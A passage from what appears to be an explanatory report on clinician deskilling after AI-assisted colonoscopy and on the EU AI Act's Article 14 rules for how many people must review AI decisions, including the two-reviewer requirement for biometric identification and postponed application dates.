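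The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital would face more risk from an AI outage lasting one afternoon than from withdrawing the AI permanently.

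van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors who rely on AI for one task may simply move their attention to others, which does harm only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off. Replying to them and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. They also raise a problem for anyone testing a cut. If people in the control group have already lost skill by using AI elsewhere, the old process will look worse than it used to be, and the AI will appear to add more than it does.

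The hybrid confirmation tree may limit this loss, because the first person has to make a judgment before seeing the AI's. No long-term study has tested this.

### Where the law fixes the number of checks

The law sometimes sets a minimum number of people who must check a decision. The European Union's AI Act does this for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary skills, training and authority have independently checked and confirmed it. This amounts to series approval with two human reviewers. It rules out the hybrid confirmation tree, in which one person and the software can settle a case if they agree.

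The two people can come from the same organization, and one of them may be the person operating the system, according to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

For other high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 14 does not set a number of reviewers. It requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, overrule them, stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. An employer could therefore go from two human reviewers to one without breaching this article if the remaining oversight suits the risks.

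These requirements do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
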